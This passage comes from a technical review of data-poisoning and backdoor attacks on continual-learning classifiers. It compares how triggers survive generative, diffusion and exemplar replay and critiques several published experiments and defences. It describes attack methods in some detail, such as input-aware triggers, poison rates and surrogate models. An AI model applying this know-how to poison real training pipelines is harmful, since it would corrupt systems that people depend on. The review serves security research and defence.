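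The poison consists of backdoor samples, but nobody shows the finished model a trigger. The attack works only if the generator stops reproducing the trigger but still attaches the false label.

### Faithful and lossy replay

Suppose the attacker adds a mark to a quarter of the 0s in the first task and labels them "1". The classifier learns to label marked 0s as 1s but still recognises ordinary 0s, so its clean accuracy looks normal. Kang and colleagues use a separate conditional generator for each task, and the first task's generator learns from the same poisoned samples. When it generates 1s for replay during the second task, some of the images should be based on the attacker's 0s.

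If the generator copies the mark faithfully, the new classifier trains on marked 0s labelled "1", as the old one did, and learns the same exception. The model keeps its backdoor but stays accurate on clean images, so an attack meant to cause forgetting fails.

If the generator leaves out the mark, the new classifier trains on plain 0s labelled "1". Nothing distinguishes these images from correctly labelled 0s, so the classifier can fit the false labels only by misclassifying ordinary 0s, which lowers its accuracy on the first task.

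A replay buffer is always faithful in this sense, so the forgetting attack needs a generator, and probably a conditional one. In marginal replay, the saved classifier would label a plain 0 correctly, so the attack should do little harm. This is an inference from the design, since Kang and colleagues tested only conditional generators.

### Triggers that depend on the image

The attacker needs a trigger that the classifier can learn but the generator can't. Most triggers don't meet this requirement, because a generator that lost obvious features of its training images would be useless for replay. Kang and colleagues found that most of the generators they tried could reproduce a small white square at the centre of the image. When they added squares, triangles and circles in random colours at random positions, a GAN easily reproduced those too.

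The trigger that worked was "input-aware", a type Nguyen and Tran introduced in 2020. It depends on the image's content, so every poisoned image has a different trigger. In these experiments, each trigger could change at most 5% of the pixels.

The random shapes were probably easy to learn because they were unrelated to the digits. A generator can learn shapes and digits separately, and any combination of the two will look like the training data. An input-aware trigger matches only its own image, so the generator has to learn how each trigger relates to its image. Kang and colleagues argue that this takes many more samples and that the generators have limited capacity, but they leave a theoretical analysis to future work. The classifier's task is easier because it only has to recognise these triggers.

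### Accuracy on past tasks

The main experiments used MNIST split into five pairs of digits, with a GAN as the generator and 100 passes over each task. The attacker gave 25% of each task's images a trigger and a false label, and added triggers to another 15% without changing their labels. The attack altered 40% of the data.

Without a generator, accuracy on each finished task quickly fell to 0% once the next task began. With a generator trained on clean data, accuracy on finished tasks stayed high. With a poisoned generator, it fell to around 25%, while accuracy on the current task still reached nearly 100%. The next table shows how the damage changed with the amount of poison.

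| Triggered images with false labels | Triggered images with true labels | Attacker's surrogate classifier | Accuracy on past tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | Same architecture as the victim | about 25% |
| 15% | 10% | Same architecture | about 30% |
| 5% | 5% | Same architecture | above 70% |
| 5% | 5% | Different architecture | 35% |

The attacker prepares the poison on surrogates for the victim's classifier and generator. Kang and colleagues present the last row as evidence that the attack works at a lower poison rate and without knowing the victim's architecture. But the attacker did far more damage with the mismatched surrogate than with the matched one, reducing accuracy from 90% to 35%, and they don't explain why. They also report no repeated runs or margins of error. The gap could be due to chance or another difference between the two experiments, so the effect of 5% poison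 is very uncertain.

Even 5% is a high rate for an attacker who controls only part of the data. Each MNIST task has about 12,000 training images, so 5% means 600 false labels and 25% means 3,000. Umer and Polikar's attacks needed only 1%. Although the triggers are hard to see, the false labels are visible, and at 25% someone who checked 20 random images would expect to find five of them.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks fell to 0%, the same as with no generator. Kang and colleagues also trained a model on Fashion-MNIST and then on MNIST, with the same ten labels for both. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 92% to 14% without a generator, to 66% with a clean one, and to 17% with a poisoned one. When a VAE replaced the GAN, accuracy after the attack was 27%. The results were similar on permuted MNIST and on a sequence of ten tasks made from handwritten letters and digits.

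For comparison, they also flipped 25% of the labels on split MNIST without adding triggers. Accuracy on the current task dropped below 20% from the second task onwards, which any learner would notice. When triggers are added, checking accuracy on the current task doesn't reveal the false labels.

### What survives the generator

Kang and colleagues ran two experiments on split MNIST to test whether the generator loses the trigger. In one, they trained a detector for each type of trigger and used it to count triggers in generated images. The detectors were 97% accurate. A white square in the corner appeared in almost the same share of generated images as of training images. The input-aware trigger appeared in only 40% of generated images when 90% of the training images carried it, so the generator either lost more than half of the input-aware triggers or distorted them too much for the detector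 to recognize.

In the other experiment, they poisoned 25% of the images, trained a generator on them, and then trained a new classifier on the generator's output. They tested this classifier on triggered images and counted any misclassified image as a successful attack. The success rate was 100% with the white square and about zero with the input-aware trigger.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that a fixed trigger passes through this generator with its false label and that an input-aware trigger mostly does not. But the success rate of zero is hard to reconcile with the claim that the generator loses the input-aware trigger and keeps the false label. If every misclassified image counts as a success, a rate of zero means that the new classifier recognised almost every triggered image correctly. If its generated training images had carried false labels, it should have made many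 errors.

### Do the false labels cause the forgetting?

A rough count suggests that the false labels are too few to explain the collapse by themselves. Suppose the attacker mislabels a share q of the 0s and each trigger survives the generator with probability s. If the generator keeps every false label, the share of plain 0s that return with the wrong label is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

With q at 25%, the share of plain 0s with the wrong label is 25% if no triggers survive. If 44% survive, as the detector's figures of 40% and 90% suggest, the share is 16%. Either way, at least three quarters of the plain 0s carry the right label, so a classifier that learned the most common label for each kind of image would still classify them correctly. Memorising individual errors could lower its accuracy somewhat, but a classifier with 25% accuracy gets most images wrong.

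Kang and colleagues also checked the labels of the replayed images with a classifier trained on clean MNIST. Its predictions differed from 24% of the labels, which they describe as not very high. Their breakdown by digit makes the problem harder to explain, because images that looked like a 0 or a 1 but carried some other label made up only 1.3% of all replayed images. The first task supplies a fifth of the images, so if all its false labels had survived, the figure would be about 5%.

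A different mismatch was much more common. The checking classifier identified about 27% of the images labeled "0" or "1" as digits from 2 to 9, which the first task's generator had not been trained on. Some may have come from later tasks, if the attacker was allowed to label later digits "0" or "1". Others may have been 0s and 1s so distorted that the classifier misclassified them. Kang and colleagues do observe that the poisoned generator tends to turn triggers into random noise.

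Distortion in the generated images could cause forgetting even if every label were correct. The classifier might learn to tell real images from generated ones, as may have happened in the *PACOL* experiments. During the second task, it could then give any sharp image one of the new labels, and so would misread sharp test images of 0s and 1s.

This would also explain the success rate of zero, because the new classifier in that experiment trained only on generated images, with no real ones from a new task for comparison. In the label-flipping test, however, 25% false labels on real images reduced accuracy on the current task to below 20%, so false labels can evidently do more harm in this setup than the count above predicts.

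An experimenter could separate the two explanations by repeating the attack with the same triggers and only true labels. If performance on past tasks still collapsed, the distorted images would be the cause. The attacker also poisons every task, including the one that follows the task being tested. Poisoning only the first task would show how much of the damage comes from replaying old poisoned data and how much from the new data.

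A filtering test fits either explanation. Before each new task, Kang and colleagues filtered the generated images with a one-class SVM set to reject a chosen share of them. It worked best when it rejected about 25%, the true poison rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. Accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50% on MNIST and almost to zero on CIFAR-10. The same filter easily caught clean images with flipped labels, so the generator seems to make false labels harder to find. But if the remaining images are distorted too, removing the mislabelled ones would not be enough to restore accuracy.

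### Which triggers diffusion models reproduce

Kang and colleagues used generators that newer models were already overtaking in 2023. Much recent work on generative replay uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) calls them particularly attractive for replay because their images are faithful to the training data. Whether they reproduce triggers as faithfully depends on the trigger, the model and how much of the data carries the trigger.

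The closest test of a fixed trigger with false labels is in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The attacker added a trigger to 10% of the images, all from other classes, and labelled them as garbage trucks. Pan and colleagues then generated 1,000 images of "garbage trucks" and sorted them with a separate classifier.

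| | Wrong object | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 54% | 19.4% |
| Without the trigger | 0.5% | 26.1% |

Only 0.5% of the generated images had lost the trigger and kept the false label, the combination that Kang and colleagues' attack needs. More than half had kept both, so this generator would mostly pass on the backdoor. The trigger appeared in 73.4% of the generated images, compared with 10% of the training data, an increase Pan and colleagues call "trigger amplification". But about half of the training images labelled as garbage trucks already had the trigger, so the real increase was from roughly 50% to 73%.

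The table also shows that the generator drew the trigger on a garbage truck in 19.4% of the images, although no garbage truck in the training data had one. The argument about faithful and lossy replay leaves out this outcome. These images are correctly labeled, so they do not teach a classifier to confuse one object with another. This was the main way the trigger appeared at low poison rates. From a poison rate of about 5%, triggered images increasingly showed the wrong object.

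Pan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the poisoned originals and on the generated images. The next table gives their results at a poison rate of 5%. Caltech15 is another set of photographs. The third trigger on each data set slightly warps the whole image.

| Data set and trigger | Attack success, poisoned originals | Attack success, generated images | Clean accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
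| ImageNette, first pattern | 99.4% | 55.6% | 94.4% |
| ImageNette, second pattern | 96.3% | 10.4% | 94.7% |
| ImageNette, warping | 99.8% | 3.4% | 91.9% |
| Caltech15, first pattern | 99.8% | 9.6% | 89.2% |
| Caltech15, second pattern | 95.9% | 64.8% | 87.3% |
| Caltech15, warping | 99.8% | 52.4% | 87.8% |

The diffusion model weakened every backdoor, but the trigger that remained most effective on one data set was among the least effective on the other. With 1% poison, the first pattern's success rate on ImageNette fell from 87.1% to 0.7%. The model seems to have lost many of the mislabelled images as well as their triggers, or to have added the triggers to correctly labelled images. If it had dropped only the triggers and kept the false labels, clean accuracy should have fallen most where the backdoor was weakest, but the opposite happened on Caltech15.

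Watermarks are a closer parallel to the input-aware trigger, because they are also faint marks that may or may not survive training. *DiffusionShield* (Cui, Ren and colleagues, 2023) trained diffusion models on watermarked images and found that a watermark was easier to detect in the output the more uniform it was across the training images. When each image had its own watermark, the models hardly learned the marks. The paper cites earlier findings that diffusion models concentrate on common patterns and neglect rare ones. These results support Kang and colleagues' reasoning, although Kang's random coloured shapes show that a mark can vary and still be easy for a generator to copy.

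More recent results with backdoors follow the same pattern. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) added triggers to images of one CIFAR-10 class, kept the correct labels, and trained diffusion models on the dataset. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. The table compares the attack success rates with those of ordinary poisoning, which uses no generator. The SIG trigger is a simple fixed pattern, while COMBAT's triggers are finely detailed and differ from image to image.

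| Trigger | Share of the class triggered | Ordinary poisoning | Through the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | All | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| SIG | Half | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| COMBAT | All | 97.7% | 75.0% |
| COMBAT | Half | 93.3% | 63.5% |

The generator reproduced the simple trigger intact when every image of the class carried it, but both triggers came out weaker when only half did. Lu and colleagues explain that a model trained on a mixture of clean and triggered images reproduces the trigger less consistently. *Hey That's Mine Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs* (2023) also reports a weaker signal when only some images in a CIFAR-10 class carried a watermark. An attacker in continual learning would usually poison far less than half of a class, so the same triggers would probably achieve less than these figures suggest.

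The type of diffusion model matters too. Many models that produce large images, including Stable Diffusion, compress each image and work on the compressed version. Lu and colleagues note that compression blurs fine triggers and that denoising smooths away more of them. When they simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on images with COMBAT triggers, the attack success rate was 2.5%. Changes to the trigger and the fine-tuning raised it to 46.5%, but those changes require control of the generator's training, which Kang and colleagues' attacker doesn't have.

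*Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested several existing watermarks. None survived the training of a new model that compresses images, but some could survive in models that work directly on pixels.

Later work suggests that compression is an obstacle only for marks that aren't designed to withstand it. *SERUM* (2026) trained new diffusion models on images that carried its own watermark, then looked for the watermark in their output. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in 52% to 97% of the images, depending on the model and the training method. *BitMark* (2025) reports 99.7% for a generator that builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise. *HMARK* (2025) argues that diffusion models are likely to pass on changes to an image's meaning, because they learn what images depict.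 These results show that an invisible mark can survive in a modern generator, but the detection rates aren't attack success rates, because a detector built for a watermark can pick up a signal too weak for a classifier to learn as a backdoor.

### What a better generator would change

A generator that copied every detail would defeat Kang and colleagues' attack but preserve the backdoor. That may be worse for the defender, since a routine test on clean images would reveal forgetting but not a backdoor.

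Higher image quality doesn't guarantee that a generator reproduces the trigger. A model that compresses images can produce a convincing digit or truck and still lose a fine trigger. Lu and colleagues' poisoned models scored close to clean ones on standard measures of image quality, even for triggers they reproduced poorly.

Such a model would also be a good test of why the original attack works, because it might drop an input-aware trigger without distorting the digit underneath. The attack should still succeed if the false labels cause the forgetting, but it should mostly fail if distorted images are the cause. No published work seems to have tested the attack on a learner with diffusion-based replay.

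Diffusion models can also deteriorate as the learner retrains them. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the noise-removal process drifts from one task to the next when the learner repeatedly updates a single model. A recent remedy, generative distillation, trains each new model to match the old model's predictions at every step of that process, which preserves image quality over more tasks. If the old model had learned to draw a trigger, this closer copying could also preserve the trigger.

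## Poisoning compared in learners with and without replay

A backdoor can persist after the task in which it was planted, even in a learner that stores no old data. Replay can help the attacker if the replayed samples are poisoned, or hinder the attacker if they are clean. To measure how much replay contributes to this persistence, experimenters have to give the same poison to learners that differ in what they keep from earlier tasks. A few studies have done this, mostly as a by-product of testing an attack, but their learners usually differ in other ways too.

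### Weight penalties can protect a backdoor

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known weight penalty, estimates each weight's importance when a task ends:

Fᵢ = average over the task's samples of (∂ℓ/∂θᵢ)²

where ℓ is the loss on one sample and θᵢ is the weight. If a small change in the weight would change the loss a lot, Fᵢ is large and the weight becomes expensive to move.

EWC averages each weight's importance over the task's training samples, including any poisoned ones. If a weight matters only for detecting the attacker's mark, and marked 0s make up 1% of the first task, its importance is about a hundredth of what it would be if it mattered as much for every image. EWC therefore protects this part of the backdoor only weakly, but that may be enough because training on clean images does little to change the weight, as in RPS-Net's classifier.

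One experiment with EWC shows that a backdoor can persist without replay. Zhong and colleagues poisoned the first of ten permuted MNIST tasks, all of which used the same ten labels, and left the other nine clean. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the final network got only 14.48% of triggered images right, averaged over all ten tasks. That was about 80 percentage points below the result without poisoning. They also tested networks trained on clean data with triggered images, so the trigger itself doesn't explain the drop.

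This result also makes it hard to see what replay adds, because if EWC already gets most triggered images wrong, a replay learner can hardly do worse. Harder images might leave more room for a difference. The attack was weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners forgot the backdoor along with much of their clean knowledge. But all four learners they tested on CIFAR-10 use replay, so those experiments don't show how learners without replay would compare.

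### The 2020 attack on elastic weight consolidation

*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) makes the stronger claim that a poisoned model trained with EWC will not forget the false information over time. The paper's experiments do not test this claim, because the attacker always poisoned the last task.

The network learned five tasks of permuted or split MNIST. The attacker left the first task clean and added images with a small grey square and a false label to later tasks, at a rate of 1%, so that the finished model would misread first-task images carrying the square. Umer and colleagues published the accuracy on first-task test sets in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the images were marked. These figures combine the results for marked and unmarked images. When half the images are marked, accuracy on the marked ones is twice the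 published accuracy minus the accuracy on unmarked images.

| Poisoned tasks | Permuted MNIST, unmarked | Permuted MNIST, marked | Split MNIST, unmarked | Split MNIST, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two to five | 98.0% | 39% | 98.6% | 54% |
| Four and five | 98.0% | 83% | 98.3% | 54% |
| Five only | 98.1% | 85% | 96.4% | 54% |

On permuted MNIST, a model poisoned only in the last task still read 85% of marked images correctly, although Umer and colleagues conclude that poisoning a single task gives the attacker complete control of the model. On split MNIST, the attack was much stronger than the 54% figure suggests, because each task has only two possible answers and a network that answered "0" to every marked image would still score about 46%.

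In the permuted results, poisoning tasks two and three in addition to four and five lowered accuracy on marked images from 83% to 39%, so the earlier poison had some lasting effect. EWC may also become harder to poison as its penalties accumulate, which would make early poison more effective even if it faded somewhat. To separate these two explanations, Umer and colleagues would have needed a run that poisoned only tasks two and three.

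They also didn't test marked images on an unpoisoned network. This matters for permuted MNIST, where later tasks move parts of the digits into the corner that the square covers. A clean network therefore learns to use those pixels, so the square might mislead it a little even without poisoning.

On split MNIST, Umer and colleagues found that poisoning one task lowered accuracy slightly more than poisoning four. They doubt that this is chance, and suggest that using a different false label in each task weakened the four-task attack. But in their table, accuracy on marked images was the same in both cases. The whole difference came from unmarked images, so it is not evidence of how strong the trigger was.

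### What generative replay adds

Zhong and colleagues also found that in deep generative replay, poison spreads more easily to later tasks than to earlier ones. When they poisoned the first permuted MNIST task, accuracy on triggered images from all later tasks fell to nearly zero. When they poisoned the last task instead, accuracy on triggered images from earlier tasks fell by only about 30%. They argue that a new backdoor must compete with the clean rule the model has already learned, whereas a backdoor planted at the start does not.

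The generator may help the early backdoor spread. In a run on split MNIST, Zhong and colleagues poisoned only the task with 0s and 1s, then looked at the images the generator produced during the third task. The trigger also appeared on generated 2s and 3s, which came from a clean task. These images could extend the backdoor to new digits if the saved classifier gave them the wrong label, but they did not count how often that happened. The backdoor also spread across tasks with EWC, which uses no generator, so replay can't be the only cause.

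Zhong and colleagues compared five learners in tests where the network knew which task each image came from. Only XdG escaped significant damage. It uses a mostly separate set of neurons for each task, which limited the spread of the poisoning.

### Six learners under the same attack

Guo, Kumar and Tourani made the widest comparison in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, testing four learners without replay and two with it. Synaptic intelligence (SI) penalises changes to important weights, as EWC does, but estimates their importance during training. A-GEM stores exemplars and adjusts any weight update that would raise the average loss on them. It uses old data mainly to constrain updates, so it is not a typical case of exact replay.

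Their attacker can do more than poison data. In one version, he controls the whole training process for the first task and places the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for that task, while later tasks are clean. In the other, he alters the code that computes the loss, and the altered code runs in every task. The next table gives the share of triggered images classified as he intended, averaged over two networks and three benchmarks: split MNIST, permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-10.

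| Learner | How it protects old tasks | Attacker controls one task | Attacker alters every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI | Weight penalty | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| EWC | Weight penalty | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| XdG | Mostly separate neurons | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| LwF | Distillation on new images | 90.2% | 95.2% |
| Deep generative replay | Generated images | 91.0% | 94.2% |
| A-GEM | Exemplars | 89.5% | 92.5% |

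The two replay learners score about the same as the other four. Deep generative replay falls within the range of those four in both columns. A-GEM has the lowest rate in the first column, but only by 0.3 percentage points. Only the first column measures persistence, because in the second the altered code can renew the backdoor in every task.

The comparison is also not quite equal, because an attacker who controlled one task used 70% of the candidate neurons in learners without replay and 90% in learners with it. Guo and colleagues made the attack stronger for replay because they had found that replay lets weights move further. On split MNIST, they measured an average weight change between tasks of 3.93 for EWC, which doesn't use replay, and 9.52 for A-GEM, which does. Replay may therefore make the attack harder, even though the success rates are similar.

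Whether a backdoor lasts seems to depend more on which neurons hold it than on replay. In A-GEM, neurons chosen for their importance to the first task changed by 0.05 on average, while randomly chosen neurons changed by 0.36. A backdoor in the important neurons lasted, but one in random neurons began to fail during the second task. A-GEM used exemplars in both cases, so they were not enough on their own to preserve the backdoor. It isn't clear whether any exemplars carried the trigger, because the attack code adds triggers during training and the buffer may have held the original images.

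The results for deep generative replay on permuted MNIST support the same conclusion. The larger network forgot most of what replay should have preserved but kept the backdoor. After the attack, its accuracy on clean images was only 35%, about the same as without the attack, yet it gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of images containing the trigger.

Guo and colleagues also compared how the attack's success rate declined over time in EWC and A-GEM, starting the attack at different tasks. On split MNIST, the rate fell by less than 2% per task in EWC and less than 0.8% in A-GEM. On permuted MNIST, the figures were 1.4% and 0.8%. The attack appears to decay more slowly with exemplars, but the stronger setting for A-GEM could explain the difference.

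Attacks that alter only the data show more clearly what replay does by itself. Guo and colleagues tested three standard backdoors on split CIFAR-10. The backdoors' success declined with deep generative replay, as it did with LwF, where the triggers failed within a few tasks. On the example image they followed, the three attacks failed at tasks two, three and four. Generative replay may have failed to preserve the backdoors because its generator handles photographs poorly. Without an attack, the generative replay learner scored 64% on this benchmark, compared with 88% for LwF.

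### Graph learners and contrastive replay

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BadGCL*, tested their own attack and ten earlier ones on several continual learners that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network. These learners combine each node's features with those of its neighbours, so an attacker can use a small group of extra nodes as a trigger. In the experiments, the attacker controlled training in the first task and poisoned a small share of its data, and all later tasks were clean.

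The table gives attack success rates after the last task for two replay learners, PDGNNs and CaT-CGL, and for SSRM, which uses regularisation instead of replay. The CoraFull dataset has 35 tasks and Reddit has 20. Each task has two classes, and the learner is given the task that each test node belongs to.

| Attack | CoraFull: PDGNNs | CoraFull: CaT-CGL | CoraFull: SSRM | Reddit: PDGNNs | Reddit: CaT-CGL | Reddit: SSRM |
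|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight graph attacks | 52.9% | 53.6% | 50.5% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 58.6% |
| Guo and colleagues' one-task attack | 83.2% | 84.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| P-Trojan | 89.4% | 91.2% | 84.7% | 88.9% | 90.4% | 87.6% |
| BadGCL | 99.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 97.3% |

All ten earlier attacks ended with a higher success rate on both replay learners than on SSRM, on both data sets. This is the most consistent measured evidence that backdoors last longer with replay. But the differences are only a few percentage points, and they may reflect better memory in general, since a learner that forgets more of everything should also forget more of a backdoor. On clean CoraFull data, SSRM forgot 3.0 points on average, compared with 0.8 for PDGNNs and 0.6 for CaT-CGL. BadGCL did not consistently last longer with replay, since SSRM kept slightly more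 of it than CaT-CGL did on CoraFull.

The eight ordinary graph attacks did even worse than they appear to in the table, because with only two possible answers, random guessing would produce the attacker's answer about half the time. Their success rates on CoraFull are barely above that, so replay preserved little or nothing of those backdoors.

When the learner had to choose among all classes, the success rates of the earlier attacks fell to between 3% and 7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to triggers that weren't designed to survive later updates. But clean accuracy collapsed too, with PDGNNs scoring 78% on CoraFull without poison and between 14% and 19% after the eight graph attacks. When a learner has forgotten nearly everything, a low attack success rate doesn't show whether replay removes a backdoor in particular. The damage is also surprisingly large given that the attacker poisoned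 only one of 35 tasks, which raises the question of how well those attacks had been adapted to continual learning.

Li and colleagues call the survival of their own attack a "persistence paradox", in which methods that prevent forgetting also preserve the backdoor. Their argument starts from the gap between two losses on first-task data:

Φ(θ) = L_backdoor(θ) − L_clean(θ)

The backdoor loss is low when triggered nodes receive the attacker's answer. If the attacker makes the gap small, and later training keeps both the gap and the clean loss small, the backdoor loss must stay small as well. The learner itself takes care of the clean loss, since preserving the first task is its purpose. Their theorem bounds the backdoor loss after later tasks by

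L_clean(θ₁) + δ + Φ(θ₁) + terms that grow with the movement of the weights

where θ₁ is the poisoned model after the first task and δ is the rise in clean loss that the learner allows.

The bound applies to any method that prevents forgetting, with or without replay. It is useful only if the weights move little, and Li and colleagues assume that the learner ensures this. This assumption is doubtful for replay, which can keep the old loss low while the weights move a long way. Guo and colleagues measured more than twice as much weight movement in A-GEM as in EWC, although with a different kind of network. BadGCL's persistence in replay learners has been measured, but the explanation for it is still supported only by argument.

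Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to samples of the same class and different features to samples of other classes. If a contrastive learner's replay buffer holds a marked 0 labelled "1", each replay should pull the features of marked images towards those of genuine 1s. The 2026 paper on Internet-of-Things devices makes this argument but reports no experiment with or without replay.

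### Clean replay against damage from a new task

Poison in a new task can also damage what a model learned earlier. Han and colleagues' attack reduces performance on a chosen old task, and BrainWash (Abbasi and colleagues, 2024) also aims to make a learner forget. Both attacks use the trained model to prepare the poison. Han and colleagues' attack needs data from more than one task, whereas BrainWash needs data from only one and recovers information about older tasks from the model.

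Replay should help against such attacks if the old exemplars are clean. When the poison makes the network worse at an old task, the loss on that task's exemplars rises, and training pushes the weights back. A learner without old data has no such correction. Weight penalties only discourage the weights from changing, and they penalize a harmful change as much as a harmless one of the same size.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, measured this protection with a simpler attack. The attacker sees only one task's data and distorts its images, for example by blurring them, without changing the labels. One version of the attack distorts every class in the task. The other distorts only half the classes, so the network can tell distorted classes from clean ones by the distortion instead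 of by the objects.

The next table shows the second version on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. The attacker blurred all the training images of one class in the third task. Each cell gives final accuracy on clean test images, first without the attack and then with it. The two figures marked "about" were calculated from the published averages.

| Learner | Tasks before the poisoned one | Poisoned task | Tasks after it |
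|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, no exemplars | 62.3% → 43.8% | 50.2% → 41.9% | 63.9% → 50.2% |
| EWC, no exemplars | 11.6% → 3.7% | 20.0% → 16.7% | 24.0% → 24.9% |
| Plain replay, 2,000 exemplars | 73.9% → 73.8% | 74.8% → about 35% | 86.4% → 86.9% |
| GDumb, 2,000 exemplars | 66.5% → about 69% | 68.0% → 34.4% | 66.7% → 67.1% |
| Joint training | 93.4% → 93.8% | 93.6% → 46.2% | 92.4% → 92.7% |

In LwF, one poisoned task lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points on earlier tasks and 13.7 on later ones. With 2,000 exemplars, accuracy did not drop noticeably on either group. The EWC result is less informative because EWC had forgotten most of the earlier classes even without an attack.

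The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 when the attacker blurred a whole task. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell from about 31% to 17% with LwF but stayed at about 38% with plain replay. Pawlak and colleagues found similar damage to LwF on Tiny ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, where accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 23.0% to 12.5%.

When Pawlak and colleagues raised the weight on distillation in LwF from 1 to 10, the damage from poisoning fell from 12.6 points to 7.4 on later tasks but rose from 3.1 to 7.1 on earlier tasks. Stronger distillation makes the network more accurate on earlier tasks to begin with, so it has more accuracy to lose there.

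The protection from exemplars depends on the assumption that the attacker poisons only one task, which Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic. Under this assumption, every exemplar from earlier tasks is clean. If the attacker poisoned several tasks, some of the exemplars that should repair the damage would also be poisoned.

Clean exemplars also protect less against a backdoor than against general damage. Training on them directly counters the errors that blur causes on ordinary old images, but it may leave the model's response to marked images unchanged, as clean replay did in Umer and Polikar's attacks.

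### The poisoned task itself

Poisoning damaged the attacked task much more in learners with replay than in LwF, which has no replay. When the attacker blurred the images in both of the task's classes, accuracy on its sharp test images fell from 50.2% to 39.9% in LwF, from 74.8% to zero with plain replay, and from 68.0% to 0.9% with GDumb. Accuracy with joint training also fell almost to zero.

This probably happens because replay mixes sharp images of other classes with the blurred ones during training. Blur then becomes a reliable sign of the poisoned classes, and the network classifies sharp images as classes whose training images were always sharp. LwF has no sharp old images during the poisoned task, so its training data lacks this contrast.

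Later replay can maintain the rule, because all the stored exemplars of the blurred classes must be blurred too. The half-blurred attack lets us compare the learners over time. The figures below show what share of its clean-run accuracy on the poisoned task each learner lost at the same stage of training.

| Learner | Right after the poisoned task | After two more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LwF | 32% | 17% |
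| Plain replay | 50% | 53% |
| GDumb | 49% | 49% |

About half of the relative damage to LwF disappeared during the two clean tasks that followed, while the learners with a buffer did not recover at all. However, LwF did not recover when both classes were blurred, and its loss rose from 16% right after the task to 21% at the end.

GDumb provides the clearest evidence that a replay buffer can carry poisoned data into later tasks. As Prabhu, Torr and Dokania designed it in 2020, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer. No weights pass from one network to the next, so any damage that remains after later tasks must come from the stored images.

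This result applies to heavy poisoning. The buffer held no clean images of the blurred classes, so the new network could not learn what they normally look like. The attack became much weaker when the attacker left 20% of the images in each affected class clean. In the digits example, where 1% of the first task is poisoned, the buffer would contain mostly clean images of every class. The GDumb result shows that poison can pass through the buffer, but a few marked exemplars could have a far smaller effect.

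Poisoning also had lasting effects in these experiments on LwF, which stores no images. Of the five CIFAR-10 tasks, poisoning the first did the most damage to LwF's later training. The network learned poor features at the start and then had difficulty learning useful ones, even though all the later data were clean.

### Buffer size under attack

Comparing learners with and without a buffer doesn't show how the effect of poisoning changes as the buffer grows. Ariffin and colleagues tested different buffer sizes, but their results can't show this either, because every exemplar had a false label and accuracy had already collapsed with the smallest buffer.

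When only part of a task is poisoned, a larger buffer could either weaken or strengthen the attack. A larger random sample contains more poisoned exemplars and more clean ones, in the same proportion on average. If the poison causes errors on ordinary images, the extra clean exemplars should help to correct them. If it plants a backdoor, the extra clean exemplars may have little effect on it, while the extra poisoned ones make it less likely that the buffer misses the trigger. Pawlak and colleagues used only one buffer size, and no published experiment seems to vary buffer size with a small share of poison.

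## Defences for replay-based learners

Umer and Polikar ended *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* by naming defences as future work. Their defence appeared in Umer's 2023 dissertation and a 2024 journal paper, both titled *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*. A 2025 review of the field by Pawlak and colleagues cites only one other poisoning defence designed for continual learning, by Wang, Hayase and colleagues, which is for models that many devices train together.

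### A visible decoy

In Umer and Polikar's defence, the defender adds decoy data with a random, visible pattern during training instead of looking for poisoned samples. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to use a faint pattern, and the defence relies on the defender's stronger pattern overpowering it. If this works, the model classifies triggered images correctly even though it trained on the poison. The defender doesn't need to know the target task, the target class, or the trigger's shape, size or position.

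The abstracts of the paper and the dissertation both report a considerable gain in robustness for several common learners with exact or generative replay, tested on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neither abstract names a learner or gives a success rate, so they don't show which kind of replay gained more or whether the tests included RPS-Net or iTAML. They also omit how the defender labels the decoys and whether test images receive the pattern too.

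Suppose the defender creates decoys by putting a bright square on some training images and keeping their labels. The network learns from the poison that a faint mark means "1", and from the decoys to judge images with a square by their shape. These lessons don't conflict, because the defender doesn't know the mark and so can't train the network on a marked 0 labelled "0". The network therefore has little reason to ignore the mark when a test image carries only the mark. If the defender also adds the square to every test image, both patterns are present and the stronger one may determine the prediction. Adding the square at test time as well is therefore the more plausible defence, at least in theory.

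Picking the training images for decoys at random weakens this defence. If 1% of the task's images are poisoned, about one decoy in a hundred would be a marked 0 labelled "1", which would teach the network to classify marked 0s as "1" even when the square is there.

The decoy should work well with replay. A buffer replays it unchanged, and a generator may reproduce it more accurately than it reproduces the trigger, just as Kang and colleagues' generator reproduced a white square more accurately than input-aware triggers.

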